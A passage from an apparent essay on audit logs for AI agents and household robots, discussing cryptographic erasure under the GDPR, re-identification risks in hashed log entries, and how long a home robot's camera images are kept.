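3. The encrypted details become unreadable. Their hash in the log stays the same, so the chain and any outside anchor still verify.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a variant for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls. The gateway deletes the encrypted details themselves but keeps the log's rows and hashes. This technically allows deletion without breaking the chain, but no court or regulator has endorsed the design.

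Destroying a key erases the data it encrypts only if no one can recompute the key. In the flight recorder, Bindschaedler and colleagues derive all the epoch and event keys from one master secret. Anyone with that secret can recompute a destroyed key, and destroying the secret itself would make every encrypted entry unreadable. To erase one person's details, the operator would have to delete the encrypted data or use independent random keys from the start.

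It is unclear whether cryptographic erasure satisfies the GDPR. The law protects information about anyone who can be identified by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. An employer can argue that nobody can identify the candidate from text that nobody can read. But the text still exists, a forgotten backup may contain the key, and future computers may break the encryption. In 2018, France's data-protection authority wrote that making data on a blockchain inaccessible in this way comes close to erasure but is not strictly the same. The case for cryptographic erasure is weakest when the encrypted data are on a public blockchain, because nobody can delete all the copies.

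The data left in the log can also identify someone. An insider who knows the rest of the candidate's record could hash both possible versions, one with a rejection and one without, and see which matches the hash in the log. Adding random data before hashing would prevent this, as it would for the robots' floor readings, provided the employer also destroys the random data. The entry's time and labels, such as the tool's name, stay readable, and in a small firm they may be enough to show whose application it was.

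An operator could abuse the same procedure to destroy evidence against itself, and the log would still pass every test. One safeguard is to log each erasure with its date and legal basis, and to require approval from someone outside the team that runs the agent.

### A recorder in the living room

Logging everything a home robot senses would place the household under surveillance, whether or not anyone later asked for erasure. At the rate suggested for the ethical black box, one camera image every ten seconds, a robot that ran continuously would store about 1.6 million images in six months. They would show children, visitors and carers who never agreed to be recorded. Police, insurers or divorce lawyers might later want the images for purposes unrelated to safety. Sealing the images would make things worse for the people in them, because sealed images are more convincing as evidence.

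Article 12 arguably requires only relevant events to be recorded, so a log could record that a robot detected a person 40 centimetres away and stopped, without keeping an image. But without the image, an investigator could not check whether the robot had mistaken a coat for a person or failed to recognise a person.

Another option is for the robot to overwrite images after a few minutes unless there is an incident, as crash recorders in cars do. The robot would keep the images from around the time of a collision or a call for help. This removes most of the surveillance, but depends on the robot noticing the incident. If Rose's robot failed to recognise her fall, it might overwrite the images of it.

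The images could also stay in the home, encrypted with a key held by the resident, while the manufacturer receives only their hashes. The manufacturer could not view the images, but the hashes would make any alteration by the resident detectable. However, the resident could refuse to unlock the images when a carer needed them to answer an accusation, and a resident with dementia might lose the key.

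A household robot's camera images become a means of surveillance when someone stores them and can search them later. The weakest defense of recorders is therefore that the cameras see the household anyway. The privacy objection is persuasive against keeping months of raw images, but much less so against keeping a log of decisions. A reasonable compromise would keep the decisions for months and the images for a day, with a button that lets the resident save the images for longer. A day gives someone who falls in the evening time to get help before the images are deleted.
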